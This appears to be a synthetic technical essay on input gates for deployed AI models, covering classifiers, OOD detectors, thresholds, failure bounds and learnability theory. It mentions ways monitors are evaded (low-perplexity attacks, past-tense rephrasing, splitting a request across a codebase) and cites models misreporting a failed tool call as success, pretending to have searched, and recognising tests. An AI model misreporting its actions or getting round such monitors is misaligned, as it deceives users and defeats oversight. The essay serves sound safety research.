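# Screening the inputs of a deployed AI model with prompt classifiers and out-of-distribution detectors

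## What an input gate does and what it would have to guarantee

An input gate scores each context sent to a deployed AI model, before or while the model answers. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including the user's messages, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any documents or tool output that software has added. Depending on the score, the system lets the model handle the request, refuses it, or sends it to a weaker model or a human reviewer. AI companies use gates mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. More broadly, a gate could also keep a model out of situations in which nobody has checked how it behaves.

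The state of such safeguards now affects which models reach the public. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

The broader job exists because a developer can test a model on only a finite set of contexts before release, and users bring others afterward. The test results may not carry over to those new contexts, even though the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same, because its output also depends on the context. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that the test format can change measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and warns developers against relying on multiple-choice questions alone.

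Ordinary evaluations have other weaknesses as a guide to deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that test suites can be too narrow, that testers pick prompts for being difficult or adversarial, and that models can often recognise a test. When this OpenAI team had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real traffic, the model labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests and 5.38% of real conversations. To address these weaknesses, the team takes real conversations with an older model and has the new model write the next reply. This covers common situations much better than rare ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

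### A score, a threshold and an action

A gate consists of a score, a threshold and an action. The score is a number computed from the context, and it is higher when the context is more suspect. The gate flags the context if the score is above the threshold. The action is what happens to a flagged context.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the gate that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a student asks Claude which gases form when two cleaning products mix. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier, scores the exchange first. It reads the model's internal activations, numbers that the model computes anyway, so running it on all traffic adds very little computation. If the probe's score is under its threshold, the student gets an answer. Otherwise the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the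 probe's output plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. For example, if the probe gives +1 and the larger classifier −3 (invented numbers), the final score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, and with a final threshold of 0 the student still gets an answer. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the complete gate flagged 0.05%, or about 550 escalations and 5 refusals per 10,000 exchanges.

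Google's version, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), sets two thresholds on the probe's score. Inputs that score between them go to a more expensive language model, so widening the range between the thresholds raises the cost.

Developers often choose a threshold using only harmless examples, called the calibration set. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold t so that P(S(x) > t) = α, where S(x) is the score of a safe conversation x of a familiar kind and α is 1% for their main results. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In both cases, the developer fixes the false alarm rate in advance and has to accept the resulting catch rate. Some developers deliberately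 accept more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes classifiers set to trigger on some requests that the company knows are likely benign.

An input gate can redirect a flagged request instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a request that sets off a classifier on Claude Fable 5 goes to Opus 5, a capable model with less biological ability. Users can turn off this automatic switch. Anthropic's help pages explain that a blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry or manually send it to a less capable model.

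### Looking for harm and looking for the unfamiliar

A developer can base the score on how harmful an input looks or on how much it differs from the inputs the developer tested. Prompt classifiers score harm, which they learn to recognize from labelled examples of harmful and harmless inputs. A prompt classifier built from a language model is called a guard model. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors measure how much an input differs from a reference set, and they need no examples of inputs outside that set.

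The two questions can have different answers, as the table shows for a model whose testers worked only in English. A context is "assessed" if the developer considers the results of pre-deployment evaluation applicable to it, though this definition obscures a dispute.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessed** | A chemistry homework question in English | A plain request for a nerve-agent recipe, of a kind the testers tried many times |
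| **Unassessed** | The same homework question in Swahili | The nerve-agent request cut into pieces and scattered through a codebase, a trick the testers never tried |

A perfect prompt classifier would flag the right-hand column and a perfect OOD detector the bottom row. Only the classifier should flag the plain nerve-agent request, since the evaluation has already covered how the model responds to it. Only the OOD detector should flag the Swahili homework, and Feng and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement. Their guard model flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations in their benchmark. After they added an OOD detector based on Mahalanobis distance (roughly, how far the model's internal activations lie from those for familiar text), the combination flagged 98.4%. Those flags are false alarms about harm, but they correctly identify unfamiliar inputs, because the training data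 contained no such conversations.

One kind of failure doesn't fit the table well. In an example from the same benchmark, a user asks an assistant to add an item to a to-do list, the function call fails, and the assistant reports success. The request is harmless, and function calls had always worked in the training data. Checking the request for harmful content would therefore find nothing, which is a good reason to check for unfamiliar inputs as well. On the test set with this kind of deception, the guard model caught 0.6% of cases, even though it also read the replies, and adding the Mahalanobis detector raised that only to 2.7%.

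Contexts can also be unfamiliar in different ways. Covariate shift changes how the inputs look but not the task, as with the homework in Swahili. In semantic shift, the requests are of a new kind, as when users of a chat model start asking it to make bank transfers. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines OOD detection in terms of semantic shift, as rejecting inputs that belong to none of a classifier's known classes, and notes that a more general definition might include covariate shift. The narrower definition seems too narrow for a language model, because format alone can change measured safety by many points, and putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get it past a model's safety training.

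Both questions predate chatbots. In 1970 C. K. Chow showed that a classifier should decline to answer when its confidence in the best label falls below a level that depends on how bad errors and rejections are. This "reject option" assumes that inputs come from the familiar distribution. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives a case where some inputs come from outside that distribution, and Chow's rule accepts everything while the best possible rule rejects everything. In the 1990s engineers developed novelty detection for machines such as helicopter gearboxes. They had plenty of readings from healthy operation but very few from failures, so they trained their detectors on the healthy readings alone. The idea reached chatbots in 2023 with the perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and some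 automated attacks worked by adding near-gibberish to a prompt. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that admits a prompt only if its log perplexity is below a threshold, and found that attacks optimised for low perplexity could almost always get past the simplest version. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) concluded that such filters are not practical on their own, because perplexity varies so much between texts that any single threshold gives many false positives or false negatives. Guard models also date from 2023, when Meta released Llama Guard, which checks both users' prompts and models' replies.

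### Counting a gate's mistakes

Take 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are bad, meaning that the gate ought to flag them.

| | Flagged | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the gate flags, here 99 / 9,900, or 1%. Recall is the share of bad prompts that it flags, 80 / 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are bad, 80 / 179, or about 45%. Precision depends heavily on how common bad prompts are. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 were bad, the same gate would raise about 125 false alarms for every bad prompt it caught, and precision would fall below 1%.

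AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen bad prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on any threshold, and a value of 0.5 is guessing while 1 is perfect ranking. The table contains 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs. In 80 × 9,801 of them (79.2%), the order is right because the bad prompt is above the threshold and the harmless one is below it. In 20 × 99 of them (0.2%), the order is wrong. The table doesn't determine the order of the remaining pairs, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.792 to 0.998. One can therefore infer rather little from a high AUROC about how a gate performs at its operator's chosen threshold, or from that performance about the AUROC.

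It also helps to check how a published rate is defined. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% from the Sonnet 4.5 trial as a refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The two are nearly the same as long as nearly all traffic is harmless, but neither measures the gate's recall.

### The bound on failures in service

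Suppose a developer wants to say that a model will fail in service no more often than it failed in testing. A failure in service happens either on an assessed context or on an unassessed context that the gate has admitted. Three quantities are enough to bound the total:

- r, the failure rate measured on assessed contexts
- u, the share of traffic that is unassessed
- m, the share of that unassessed traffic that the gate misses

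Failures on assessed contexts make up at most r of all traffic. Failures on unassessed contexts cannot outnumber the unassessed contexts that get in, which make up u × m. So:

failure rate in service ≤ r + u × m

If the measured failure rate is 1 in 100,000, 2% of traffic comes from unassessed contexts and the gate misses half of that traffic, the bound is 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01001, or about 1%. The gate's misses account for 99.9% of the bound, so making the model ten times safer on the test set would barely change it. To make the gate's term as small as the measured failure rate, the gate would have to miss no more than 1 in 2,000 unassessed contexts, a recall of 99.95%.

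Current detectors fall far short of that. Feng and colleagues report that a guard model combined with two OOD detectors has an average recall of 45.7% at a 1% false-positive rate, up from 38.8% for the guard model alone. Those averages include one test set of familiar harmful conversations; over the seven unfamiliar sets, the averages are about 39% and 31%. These figures cannot be used directly in the formula, because they measure recall on unsafe conversations, whereas m concerns all unassessed contexts, including harmless ones. The Swahili result is closer to the quantity the formula uses, and it is far better. But even a detector that caught 98.4% of everything unfamiliar would leave a gate term of 32 in 100,000, which is 32 times the measured failure rate.

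The bound is pessimistic in that it treats every missed context as a failure. If the model failed on only 1% of the unassessed contexts that passed the gate, the gate's term in the example would drop from 1% to 0.01%. But nobody has measured that failure rate, since a context with a measured failure rate would count as assessed. The assumption is also less pessimistic than it looks when attackers are involved, because they look for contexts that both pass the gate and make the model fail.

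The bound is optimistic in assuming that each assessed context makes up the same share of deployment traffic as it did of the evaluation. Suppose 1% of the test set consists of long legal documents, on which the model fails once in 1,000 times, and the model never fails on the rest. The measured rate is 1 in 100,000. If a law firm signs up and such documents grow to 10% of traffic, the rate becomes 10 in 100,000, although the developer has assessed every context and the gate has nothing to flag. Williams and colleagues likewise say that their forecasts hold only for the traffic they sampled. Their largest miss for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. They trace most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real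 one, and estimate that with a faithful environment their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. So r can be very inaccurate even when the mix of conversations has hardly changed. It also takes many tests to establish. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

A gate that flags everything would satisfy the bound and be useless, so a guarantee also needs a limit on false alarms. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) includes false alarms in the total risk. It splits that risk into a part from familiar inputs and a part from outside inputs, weights each by its share of traffic, and assigns separate losses to rejecting a familiar input, accepting an outside one and rejecting an outside one. The best policy rejects an input whenever accepting it would lead to a higher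 average loss. If the gate passes flagged requests to another model, that model's failures need a bound as well.

All of this assumes that the share of outside traffic, u, is known, but the 2% in the example is a guess. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) formally makes the point that a developer with only familiar data can learn nothing from it about how often outside inputs will come. If the true share were 10%, the same gate would give a bound of 5%, and no test on the reference set would have revealed the difference.

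## Stating which contexts have been assessed

The bound divides contexts into assessed and unassessed, and a gate can enforce that division only if someone can specify where the line is. Suppose a company tests a billing assistant on 5,000 billing questions, all in English, and then opens it to customers. One customer asks in Spanish why she was charged twice. Another asks in English whether a clause in his tenancy agreement is enforceable. A third pastes in forty billing questions with sample answers and adds his own question at the end.

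The company can't settle these cases by checking whether the same text is in its test set, because even ordinary English billing questions almost never match a test word for word. If only ten words were plausible at each step of a 20-word question, there would still be 10²⁰ such questions, and 5,000 tests would cover one in 20 quadrillion of them. A useful definition therefore has to specify which differences matter.

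Three definitions are in use. Under a distribution definition, a context is unassessed if it is unlikely under the test data. Under a scope definition, it is unassessed if the model fails on it. Under a specification, it is unassessed if it falls outside a written list of permitted tasks, languages, lengths and tools. They give different verdicts on the three customers:

| | Unlikely under the test data? | Does the model fail on it? | Outside the specification? |
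|---|---|---|---|
| **Billing question in Spanish** | Yes by its words, no by its subject | Probably not, if the model knows Spanish well | Yes, if the list says "English" |
| **Legal question in English** | Yes by its subject, less clearly by its words | Unknown until a lawyer checks the answer | Yes |
| **Billing question with forty examples** | Depends on how the detector treats length | Depends on what the examples teach | Only if the list limits length or pasted material |

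### Unlikely under the test data

Research on OOD detection mostly starts from the distribution definition, but "distribution" can refer to several things. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) makes the choice depend on the application. For most tasks it recommends the distribution of labels, so that only semantic shift counts. For a game-playing agent that can't transfer to other environments, it recommends the distribution of inputs. The Spanish question is in-distribution if the distribution is of labels, but out-of-distribution if it is of inputs.

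If the company chooses the inputs, it has to compute how unlikely each one is. For continuous data, such as a model's internal activations, the natural measure is probability density, which depends on how the data is represented.

If a number X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere, so no value is less likely than any other. If the developer records Y = X² instead, the density of Y is 1/(2√y), which is very large near 0 and falls to 1/2 at y = 1. A detector that flags the 5% of data with the lowest density will then flag the cases where X is above 0.95. If the developer records (1 − X)², the same detector flags the cases where X is below 0.05. Both records contain the same information as X, and the detector uses the exact density each time, so the flagged cases differ only because of how X was recorded.

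Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove a much more general version. For almost any ranking of the inputs from normal to strange, under mild conditions, there is an invertible way of rewriting the data that makes the densities follow that ranking. A common repair is to flag inputs whose density is far from the average rather than merely low (a "typicality" test). This fails too, because every input passes in a representation where the data are uniform. They conclude that a density-based detector always relies on prior knowledge about which representation is suitable, and that developers should state this knowledge openly.

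Le Lan and Dinh largely accept the objection that nobody distorts the data on purpose, but they point out that the default representation also results from choices people made for other reasons. The billing company makes such a choice when it picks an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A multilingual embedding built for search would probably put the Spanish question close to its English equivalents, while a count of words would put it far from all of them.

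Text itself consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so a sequence of them has a probability rather than a density. Relabelling the sequences doesn't change their probabilities, so the argument from X² doesn't apply directly. But the probabilities still depend on other arbitrary choices, and Le Lan and Dinh mention tokenisation (how a program cuts text into tokens) and the choice of language. Length matters even more. If each token has a probability of about 1/8, a 20-token question has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ and a 2,000-token prompt about 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁶. A threshold on total probability therefore flags the customer with forty examples for writing a lot. Averaging over tokens removes that effect but may overcorrect. A model predicts the fortieth example more easily after 39 similar ones, so his prompt could look more ordinary than any question in the test set.

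A general language model's token probabilities reflect its training text, which contains plenty of Spanish and law. To estimate which inputs are unlikely under the distribution of the 5,000 test questions, the company would need a model of those questions in particular.

A detector may estimate the probability of an input under the familiar data correctly and still misjudge whether the input came from somewhere else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish these two questions in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In one of their examples, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outside data follow an equally wide one centred on 2. The ratio of the outside density to the familiar density at a point x is e^(2x − 2). A value of −3 is very rare among familiar data, so a density detector flags it, yet it is about 3,000 times more likely to be familiar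 than to come from outside. A value of 1.5 is fairly common among familiar data, but it is 2.7 times more likely to come from outside.

This ratio stays the same under any invertible change of representation, so it avoids the problem with X², but the developer has to specify what the outside data look like. If the billing company compares its test set with the prompts that programmers send to language models, where pasted examples are common, the forty-example prompt stands out. If it compares its test set with ordinary customers' messages, such prompts are about equally rare in both, so the ratio is no basis for flagging one.

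### Beyond what the model can do

A developer who wants to prevent failures might skip all this and define the boundary by the failures themselves. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for doing so. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output matches the correct one:

scope of f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer, supplied by an imagined oracle. An input is "out of model scope" if the two differ. Each model has its own scope, and retraining the model changes it.

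They first object that the distribution definition is vague. They took an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of its test images and brightened the images in steps. Its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but there is no way to tell from these figures at which step the images left the distribution. They argue that only the training examples are unambiguously inside the distribution. In high dimensions, even ordinary test images lie outside the region formed by blending training images.

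They also tested what a perfect OOD detector would achieve. Using three familiar image collections, nine sets of outside images for each, and two networks, they simulated a detector that always distinguished familiar images from outside ones, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. When the outside images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in the median test, because the classifier also makes errors on familiar images. With altered or adversarial images, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) also reports that a classifier could handle some inputs from outside its training distribution.

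These percentages come from image classifiers and won't transfer to a billing assistant, but the reasoning still applies. If the assistant fails on 50 of its 5,000 test questions, those 50 are in the distribution but out of scope. A sensible developer would at least remove them from the examples that define "familiar" inputs. When Guérin and colleagues did the equivalent with one simple detector, its mean recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and its precision stayed at 0.68.

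Researchers can apply the scope definition because they work with labelled data, but nobody can apply it to a live question. The company would have to know the right answer to decide whether the Spanish customer's question is in scope, and *100 instances is all you need* (2024) notes that anyone who had the right answer would have no need to query the model. A language model's scope is also not quite a set, because the model samples its words at random and may answer the same question correctly 99 times and wrongly once. The company would have to pick a tolerable failure rate for each question.

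A gate can predict when the model will fail. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) is a benchmark for "assessors", models that estimate from a prompt alone whether a given language model will answer it correctly. A developer trains an assessor on records of which test prompts the language model got right, then rejects new prompts whose estimated chance of success is too low. The benchmark measures the "predictably valid region", which is the share of prompts the system can accept while keeping the error rate among them below 5%, 10% or 20%.

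*100 instances is all you need* cites earlier work in which a small model predicted and screened out almost half of a much larger model's failures before the larger model ran. But an assessor also learns from test results, so its predictions may be unreliable on unfamiliar prompts. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one attempt in which language models learned to predict their own success satisfactorily but struggled to do so on novel tasks, so their benchmark includes a second set of questions that the assessor was not trained on. For the Spanish question, the company would be relying on an assessor trained only on English.

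### Outside a written specification

Makers of automated vehicles had a similar problem because nobody can test a car on every road in every weather. They addressed it with the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, gives the industry definition of an ODD as the operating conditions for which designers built a particular driving system or feature. These include limits on weather, geography, time of day and type of road. A standard from the international standards organisation ISO (2023) sets out how to arrange these conditions in a hierarchy and write them down.

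In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the idea to AI models in general. She points out that regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not "generic" vehicles for every purpose. She considers it intractable to assess the risks of a general model without similar limits, because the model has too many possible uses. Her taxonomy covers the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics (including language) and the assets at stake. She wants a separate assessment for each intended use.

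For the billing assistant, a short specification might permit questions about invoices, charges and refunds, in English, up to 500 tokens, with one tool for looking up invoices. Under this specification, the assistant would turn away all three customers for reasons they can understand. A specification can also exclude things the model does well. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could get through a crowded hospital corridor but is barred from it at certain hours by hospital policy. If the robot leaves its permitted domain, the guarantees that depend on that domain no longer hold, whether or not the robot is physically able to continue. Similarly, the assistant may be able to answer the legal question well, but the company has not tested it on tenancy law and does not want to give legal advice.

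The main weakness of a written specification is that it includes only the conditions somebody thought to list. Suppose a customer writes, in 60 words of English, that a double charge has left her unable to buy insulin until Friday. Her message meets every line of the specification, but quite possibly none of the 5,000 test questions resembles it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) observes that experts have traditionally written these specifications by hand early in development, and proposes deriving them from data instead. That would help with forgotten conditions, but developers would again have to choose how to represent the inputs.

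The boundaries between topics are also unclear in natural language. "Are you legally allowed to charge me a late fee?" is both a billing question and a legal one. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) faced both problems in *OffTopicEval*, where they built 21 assistants by writing allowed and forbidden behaviours into system prompts. They found the space of off-topic questions too vast to test exhaustively, so they sampled it with 3,351 factual exam questions. For on-topic questions, they kept only those that all three annotators agreed were on topic. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it removes the disputed cases, which a real gate would still have to classify.

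Some models followed even these clear specifications much less reliably than others. When asked plain off-topic questions in English, Qwen-3 (235B) failed to refuse 0.7% of them, Gemma-3 (27B) 5.8% and Llama-3.3 (70B) 30.3%. In Chinese, Gemma-3 failed to refuse 49.5%. A company that tests a written rule only in English therefore learns rather little about whether the model will follow it in another language, and probably needs separate software to enforce the limits.

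A specification also goes out of date when the system changes. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) stresses that an ODD is specific to one vehicle system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. By the same reasoning, the billing company should review its list whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or a tool.

### From an average to a single context

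Each definition is meant to identify where the test results apply, but a test result is an average over many questions. If the assistant fails on 50 of the 5,000 questions, its failure rate is 1%. If all 50 failures concern closed accounts, the next customer with a closed account will very likely get a wrong answer and nearly everyone else will get a right one, so the 1% rate doesn't describe either group.

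The average also depends on the mix of questions, as it did with the law firm's long documents. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes an image classifier whose measured accuracy is 94% when the test images are mostly cats and 86% when they are mostly dogs.

Wiesbrock proposes dividing the domain into classes and estimating how often each one occurs. The classes should be split until all samples within a class are likely to have the same failure rate. He calls this the uniformity hypothesis, after a similar assumption in ordinary software testing. If it held, a test on one member of a class would give information about every other member. Wiesbrock admits that one can hardly ever produce such a division systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the classes as fine as possible.

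The same assumption can take the form of a distance condition. Let p(x) be the probability that the model fails on context x, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two contexts. The condition is that, for some constant L,

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

In words, contexts that are close together have similar failure rates. If a new question lies within distance ε of a group of tested questions whose average failure probability is r, its failure probability is at most r + Lε.

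This shows how much less a developer knows about one question than about the average. If the assistant passes all 5,000 tests, the usual rule of thumb lets the company be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below 3/5,000, or 0.06%. If only 100 of those tests resemble the new question, the bound for that neighbourhood is 3/100, or 3%, and the company still has to add Lε. Choosing a larger ε includes more neighbours but also increases Lε. The company also can't measure L from the passes alone. It would have to vary the questions and see how quickly performance changes.

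People have done many experiments of this kind, with mixed results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which changing only separators, capital letters and spacing moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another study it covers, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart. Such prompts are very close together under any sensible distance measure, so L would have to be huge. However, these are worst cases from older models.

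Typical effects are much smaller. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) compared prompts with 26 paraphrases of each. Vocabulary changes produced the largest median gain in performance, 1.26%. Some combinations of change, task and model had far larger effects. Changing word forms improved summarisation by 23.6% for Command R+ but worsened it by 16.4% for the smaller LLaMA 3 8B. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that, in two model families, smaller models were more sensitive to edits in the second half of the prompt and larger ones to edits in the first half. A distance that only counts changed words would not reflect where the edits were made.

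The most encouraging recent result comes from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies how models set priorities, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first. A language model reworded 285 prompts, and 262 of the rewrites passed a check that the meaning was unchanged. The researchers found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four models. But this result is also about averages, which would not change if ten answers flipped one way and ten the other, even though the condition above would fail for those 20 prompts.

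*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four large open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in English and Spanish, and scored each answer option on its best paraphrase instead of its original wording. This narrowed the gap between the languages. Some of the apparent difference therefore came from phrasing rather than from what the models knew, which is a reason to measure distance by meaning. The result does not show that a billing assistant would follow refund rules equally well in both languages.

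These findings suggest that the distance condition holds for most nearby pairs of contexts but fails badly for a few. A weaker condition allows the inequality to fail for a share δ of incoming contexts, which raises the average failure rate by at most δ. That may be good enough for ordinary customers, but it is little use against attackers, who may find the exceptions before the developer does. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a benchmark on which even strong models performed substantially worse under their worst-case prompts, which were often unpredictable.

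### Naming the reference and the task

The distribution definition can still be made precise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image detectors, starts from a named reference distribution over inputs and their correct labels. Another distribution is OOD relative to it if, for any share below 100%, some region contains more than that share of the other distribution and none of the reference. The paper's example is a picture of a car shown to a classifier of animals. A blurry picture of a dog is still in-distribution, because "dog" is one of the labels.

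This version withstands the argument from X². It uses the probability of whole regions, which stays the same when one rewrites the data, and never the density at a point. It also gives the detector a definite goal, which is to minimise the share of accepted probability that comes from outside:

open-space risk = accepted outside probability / (accepted outside probability + accepted familiar probability)

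Like the bound on failures, this goal needs a limit on false alarms, because a gate that accepted only one familiar billing question would have a risk of zero. Zhang and colleagues note that the underlying task also matters, and that in practice researchers more often report measures such as AUROC.

The definition is also strict. If 5% of the legal questions that customers send are also plausible billing questions, like the one about the late fee, then no region can contain 97% of the legal questions and no billing questions, so legal questions as a group do not count as OOD. Le Lan and Dinh raise a related doubt about images, since the slightest random noise makes any two collections overlap. The definition also classifies distributions, so it cannot be used to classify a single message. It sets a target for a detector but does not establish whether a detector can learn to meet it from familiar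 examples alone.

The company can say whether it has assessed a context once it names its reference data and defines what counts as the same task. For an image classifier, the list of labels defines the task. A language model has no such list, so the company has to supply one, for instance by sorting requests into types such as "disputed charge" and "refund". The legal question then falls outside the assessed contexts, and the forty-example prompt falls inside unless the company also limits prompt length. The Spanish question falls inside too unless the company makes language part of the type. If it is inside, the company is claiming that its English results hold in Spanish. The company can test that claim on representative Spanish billing questions, and 300 without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on such questions is below about 1%.

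## Whether the boundary can be learned from familiar examples alone

Suppose the billing company has chosen its reference distribution and its 5,000 test questions are a fair sample from it, but it has no examples of the prompts it wants to keep out. It can train a detector on the test questions, but it can expect the detector to flag other prompts only if it also assumes something about them. Most of the theory is about which assumptions are enough.

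No detector can be guaranteed to beat random guessing without some assumption about the outside prompts. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any familiar distribution, there is an outside distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing. For example, suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar prompts. If every outside prompt falls in the region it accepts, it catches none of them, whereas flagging 5% of all prompts at random would catch 5% of them. The outside distribution depends on the detector, so the theorem doesn't imply that any particular kind of outside prompt is undetectable.

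### Learning from one side of the line

Theorists call this problem positive-only learning. The learner gets examples only from inside a region, has to draw the region's boundary, and is tested on points both inside and outside it. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, point out that OOD detection can be viewed this way. They describe a cautious strategy called the closure rule, which accepts a point only if it lies inside every boundary that fits the examples.

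Suppose the company assumes that familiar prompts are exactly those between some minimum and maximum length, and its examples run from 6 to 480 tokens. The closure rule accepts any prompt whose length is in that range. If the assumption is right, the rule never accepts an unfamiliar prompt, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the company collects more examples.

The closure rule can fail for boundaries that are hardly more complicated. Suppose each prompt is a point on a plane, and a single straight line separates familiar prompts from the rest. Learning that line from examples on both sides is about the easiest problem in machine learning. But if all the examples are familiar prompts, the line could pass close to them in any direction, so the rule accepts only the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If the familiar prompts lie on a circle, every new familiar prompt falls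 outside the band, however many examples the company has. Other strategies don't solve the problem either. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) reviews results from 1987 to 1990 showing that almost no interesting kind of boundary, including a straight line in a plane, can be learned from one side alone.

In ordinary machine learning, a set of rules is learnable if it has a finite VC dimension, but such a set is not always learnable from positive examples alone. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3.

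### When inside and outside overlap

Zhen Fang and colleagues treat the question more generally in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They start with a collection of cases that the developer wants to be prepared for, each of which pairs a familiar distribution with an outside one. The developer also has a set of rules to choose from, such as all possible settings of a neural network. If a share α of traffic comes from outside, the risk of a rule h is

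R_α(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h)

In the simplest version, R_in is the share of familiar prompts the rule flags, and R_out is the share of outside prompts it admits. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given only n familiar examples, gets within ε(n) of the lowest risk any available rule could achieve. This margin must shrink to zero as n grows, and the same margin must hold for every case in the collection.

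They then derive a necessary condition. For every α,

lowest R_α = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

In words, one rule must do as well on both kinds of input together as two separate rules could do on one kind each.

Overlap usually violates this condition. In the earlier example of two bell curves, familiar inputs follow N(0,1) and outside ones follow N(2,1). A rule that admits everything has an R_in of 0 and a rule that flags everything has an R_out of 0, so the right-hand side is 0. But if the two kinds of input are equally common, the best single rule flags everything above 1 and is wrong 16% of the time.

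The best threshold also depends on α. It is 1 + ½ ln((1 − α)/α), which is 1 when half the traffic comes from outside and about 2.1 when a tenth does. In the second case, the best threshold gives an error rate of 7%, compared with 16% for a threshold of 1. Since familiar examples carry no information about α, no algorithm can use them to choose between the thresholds.

An operator can avoid this difficulty by fixing the false-positive rate instead of minimising total errors, since that threshold depends only on familiar inputs. The operator still has to decide which inputs should get high scores, and overlap makes that choice difficult too. Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. Suppose the outside might be centred on either 2 or −2. Scoring inputs by x gives an AUROC of 0.92 in the first case, and scoring them by −x gives 0.92 in the second.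 If the outside is an even mix of the two, the best score is the distance from 0, with an AUROC of 0.86. No single score is best in both cases, and the operator can't tell from familiar examples which case applies.

### When they are separate

Separating the two distributions doesn't by itself make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues show that no algorithm can learn detection across all non-overlapping cases if the available rules have a finite VC dimension, can accept infinitely many inputs, and include, for any given input, at least one rule that flags it. Roughly, a finite sample leaves gaps where outside prompts may fall, but a rule that flags everything in those gaps will also flag familiar prompts that haven't turned up yet.

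They also find several situations in which learning works. One is when the set of possible inputs is finite and the rules are flexible enough, because the developer could eventually see nearly every familiar input. Another is when the list of possible familiar distributions is finite and, for each one, a single rule is close to the best both for the familiar inputs and for every distribution of outside inputs that might come with them. Learning also works if familiar and outside inputs together are spread fairly evenly over a limited region, the available rules are not too flexible, and one of them makes no errors. The even spread prevents outside inputs from all falling in one tiny gap.

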